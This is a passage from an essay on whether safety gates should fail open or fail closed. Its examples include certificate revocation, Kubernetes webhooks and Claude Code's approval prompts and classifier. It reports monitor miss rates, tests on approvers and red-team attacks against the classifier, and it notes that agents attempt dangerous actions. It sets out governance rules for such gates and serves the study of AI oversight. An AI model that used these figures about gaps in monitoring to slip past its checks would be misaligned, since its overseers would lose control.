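A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate. If someone steals the site's private key, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it, and a browser can check for this by asking that organisation's server. Browsers that make these checks have generally accepted the certificate by default if no answer arrives, because otherwise an outage at one issuer could make many websites unreachable.

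An attacker who can send a user's traffic to a fake site can often block the revocation check too. The check might get an answer 99% of the time in ordinary use and almost never during an attack, so the ordinary failure rate would greatly understate the risk of ignoring failed checks.

Browser developers avoided the choice between these two failures. Chrome largely replaced online checks with a list of revoked certificates downloaded in advance, and Firefox later adopted a more complete list. The browser can check the list without waiting for a server. A gate with stored proofs avoids a deadline in much the same way, though in both cases the stored information can be incomplete or out of date.

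### "Fail" or "Ignore" in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of computers called clusters, lets operators choose whether a request proceeds when a check on it times out. Before creating or changing part of a cluster, Kubernetes can send the request to a webhook, a separate service that checks or modifies it. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, the operator can set a time limit of 1 to 30 seconds, with a default of 10. If the webhook times out, the default setting, "Fail", rejects the request, while "Ignore" lets it continue.

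Engineers at Cisco warn that one failed request to a strict webhook can stop core components from starting, and that the failure can spread until the whole cluster is down. They recommend exempting the part of the cluster that holds those components unless there is a very good reason not to. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* describes a webhook that prevents its own recovery. When the computer running it breaks down, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement elsewhere, but the webhook rejects the replacement because it lacks a required label.

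The same guidance recommends "Ignore" for webhooks that modify requests, followed by a separate check of the final result. If the webhook fails to add a required setting, the later check can still reject the request. This is a sound way to loosen one step, as long as the later check uses "Fail".

Some software defaults to the looser setting. KEDA adjusts how many copies of a program a cluster runs. Its version 2.13 documentation, *Admission Webhooks*, states that KEDA's webhooks use "Ignore" by default, so if the webhook service is down, Kubernetes creates or updates the resources without checking them. Operators who always want the check have to change the setting.

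### Approval prompts in coding agents

Human approval can become a formality when people receive too many requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users are more selective about larger decisions and reject 39% of the plans Claude presents.

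Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

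The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support its move to replace most of the prompts with an automated classifier. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It does not prove that a command is safe, but it did far better than the testers on this test.

Many users had already loosened the check. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. Some of those rules allow any command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

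### The case for some loosening

Dalrymple argues that a system's safety matters only if the system is "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The gate protects nobody if the warehouse finds gated carts too slow and buys carts without a gate instead.

Anthropic faced this problem when it designed the classifier. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000. It missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a separate set of 52 that agents had attempted in real use. A slower second stage that reviews the blocked actions cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Both miss rates are uncertain because the set of dangerous actions is so small.

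The looser version could still prevent more harm if fewer users switched it off. For example, if half of all users switched off the strict version and a tenth switched off the looser one, the strict version would stop about 47% of dangerous actions and the looser one about 75%. Those shares of users are invented, but users do face pressure to switch off checks. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted the classifier because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

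Some rules should also be removed because they are wrong. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, the airline baggage gate was nearly always wrong when it blocked an action, and removing it raised the agent's success rate. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, and removing it lowered the success rate, so an operator who loosened every gate equally would have weakened the one that worked.

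Refusing an action can also do harm, for example when a drug pump stops or a car blocks an ambulance. Operators of such systems can't assume that a stricter gate is safer.

These arguments have good replies. Users can bypass a gate only if there is another route, so a company that controls the bank credentials can make its payment gate unavoidable. A loose gate also looks better when compared with no gate than when compared with careful human review. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

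Before loosening the gate, operators should try fixes that keep the proof requirement, such as a faster verifier, stored proofs or a simpler alternative proposal. These can resolve many false rejections. A company may prefer to fail open because it costs less, but that is a poor reason if the resulting harm falls on someone else.

The people who gain from loosening the gate are often not the people at risk. The calculation with £20 refusals counts the company's costs and could easily leave out a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk. Dalrymple's thesis includes a plan to fund social scientists to develop ways for the affected groups to decide together what risks are acceptable.

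I think failing open is defensible when the possible losses are small and reversible, the people who would bear them have accepted them, and the operator keeps measuring how many timed-out actions are unsafe. It is much harder to defend for a machine that moves among people.

### Rules for changing a gate

Operators make better decisions about loosening the gate if they plan their response to timeouts before the pressure starts. For example, they might decide that if more than 5% of safe proposals time out in a week, they will buy faster processors or simplify the proposals, and leave the timeout rule unchanged. They should also set the risk limit before they see how much work it blocks, because otherwise they tend to choose whatever limit lets the current system run.

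Changes to the verifier or the world model need testing on cases their designers have not seen. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened its classifier against them. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks it had kept back. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught, which a single overall score would not have shown.

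When an emergency requires an exception, the waiver should expire automatically. In the example with two unsafe actions a day, failing open for one day while engineers repair the verifier lets through two on average. If nobody remembers to restore the rule, the total reaches 730 in a year. The waiver should also name the types of action it covers, so that a problem with invoices doesn't open the gate for other actions.

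Kubernetes' guidance suggests first running a new webhook that modifies requests in a small test area, with its failure policy set to "Ignore", to find mistakes before they disrupt anything. A similar trial is useful for a verification gate if the actions in the test area can't do serious harm. The trial needs an end date, because until someone switches the gate to default-deny, it will keep allowing actions when the proof search times out.

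#### Recording what went through

Every override should leave a record of the proposed action, the state, the verifier's result, the model and specification versions, and the approver. If an overnight rerun refutes an action that someone allowed, engineers can search the records for similar actions before the next shift.

The record has to include actions that went through without an answer. Kubernetes counts rejected requests and separates webhook errors from deliberate refusals, which helps operators see whether a webhook is broken or strict. But it counts a timeout only if the webhook's failure policy is "Fail". An operator who switched to "Ignore" would stop seeing timeouts in the count, even if the webhook timed out as often as before.

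The Kubernetes documentation also includes an example of a "breakglass" rule that lets authorised users' requests skip a webhook. The webhook can't log these requests, so the operator needs another log that those users can't edit.

Operators can test human approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that the system will not carry out even if they approve it. If the approvers catch only one in seven, their approval is not much of a safeguard. Sending them fewer requests may help more than asking them to concentrate.

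#### Who may change the rule

The person responsible for deliveries should not decide alone whether the gate is too strict. After the Tempe crash, Uber moved its operational safety and training teams into a new safety department, independent of the teams that developed and tested the cars. It also let any employee report a concern and request that testing stop.

The agent must not be able to change the gate either. Claude Code's classifier has a default rule against an agent modifying its own permission settings. While active, it also sets aside users' broadest existing approval rules, so commands can't use them to skip the check. Likewise, the payment agent should have no write access to the gate's time budget, its list of approved payees or its world model.

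More people can be allowed to tighten the gate than to loosen it. A warehouse worker who sees a cart behaving strangely should be able to stop it without asking for approval, if stopping there is safe. Letting the cart move again without a proof should require approval from a second person who has no deliveries waiting.
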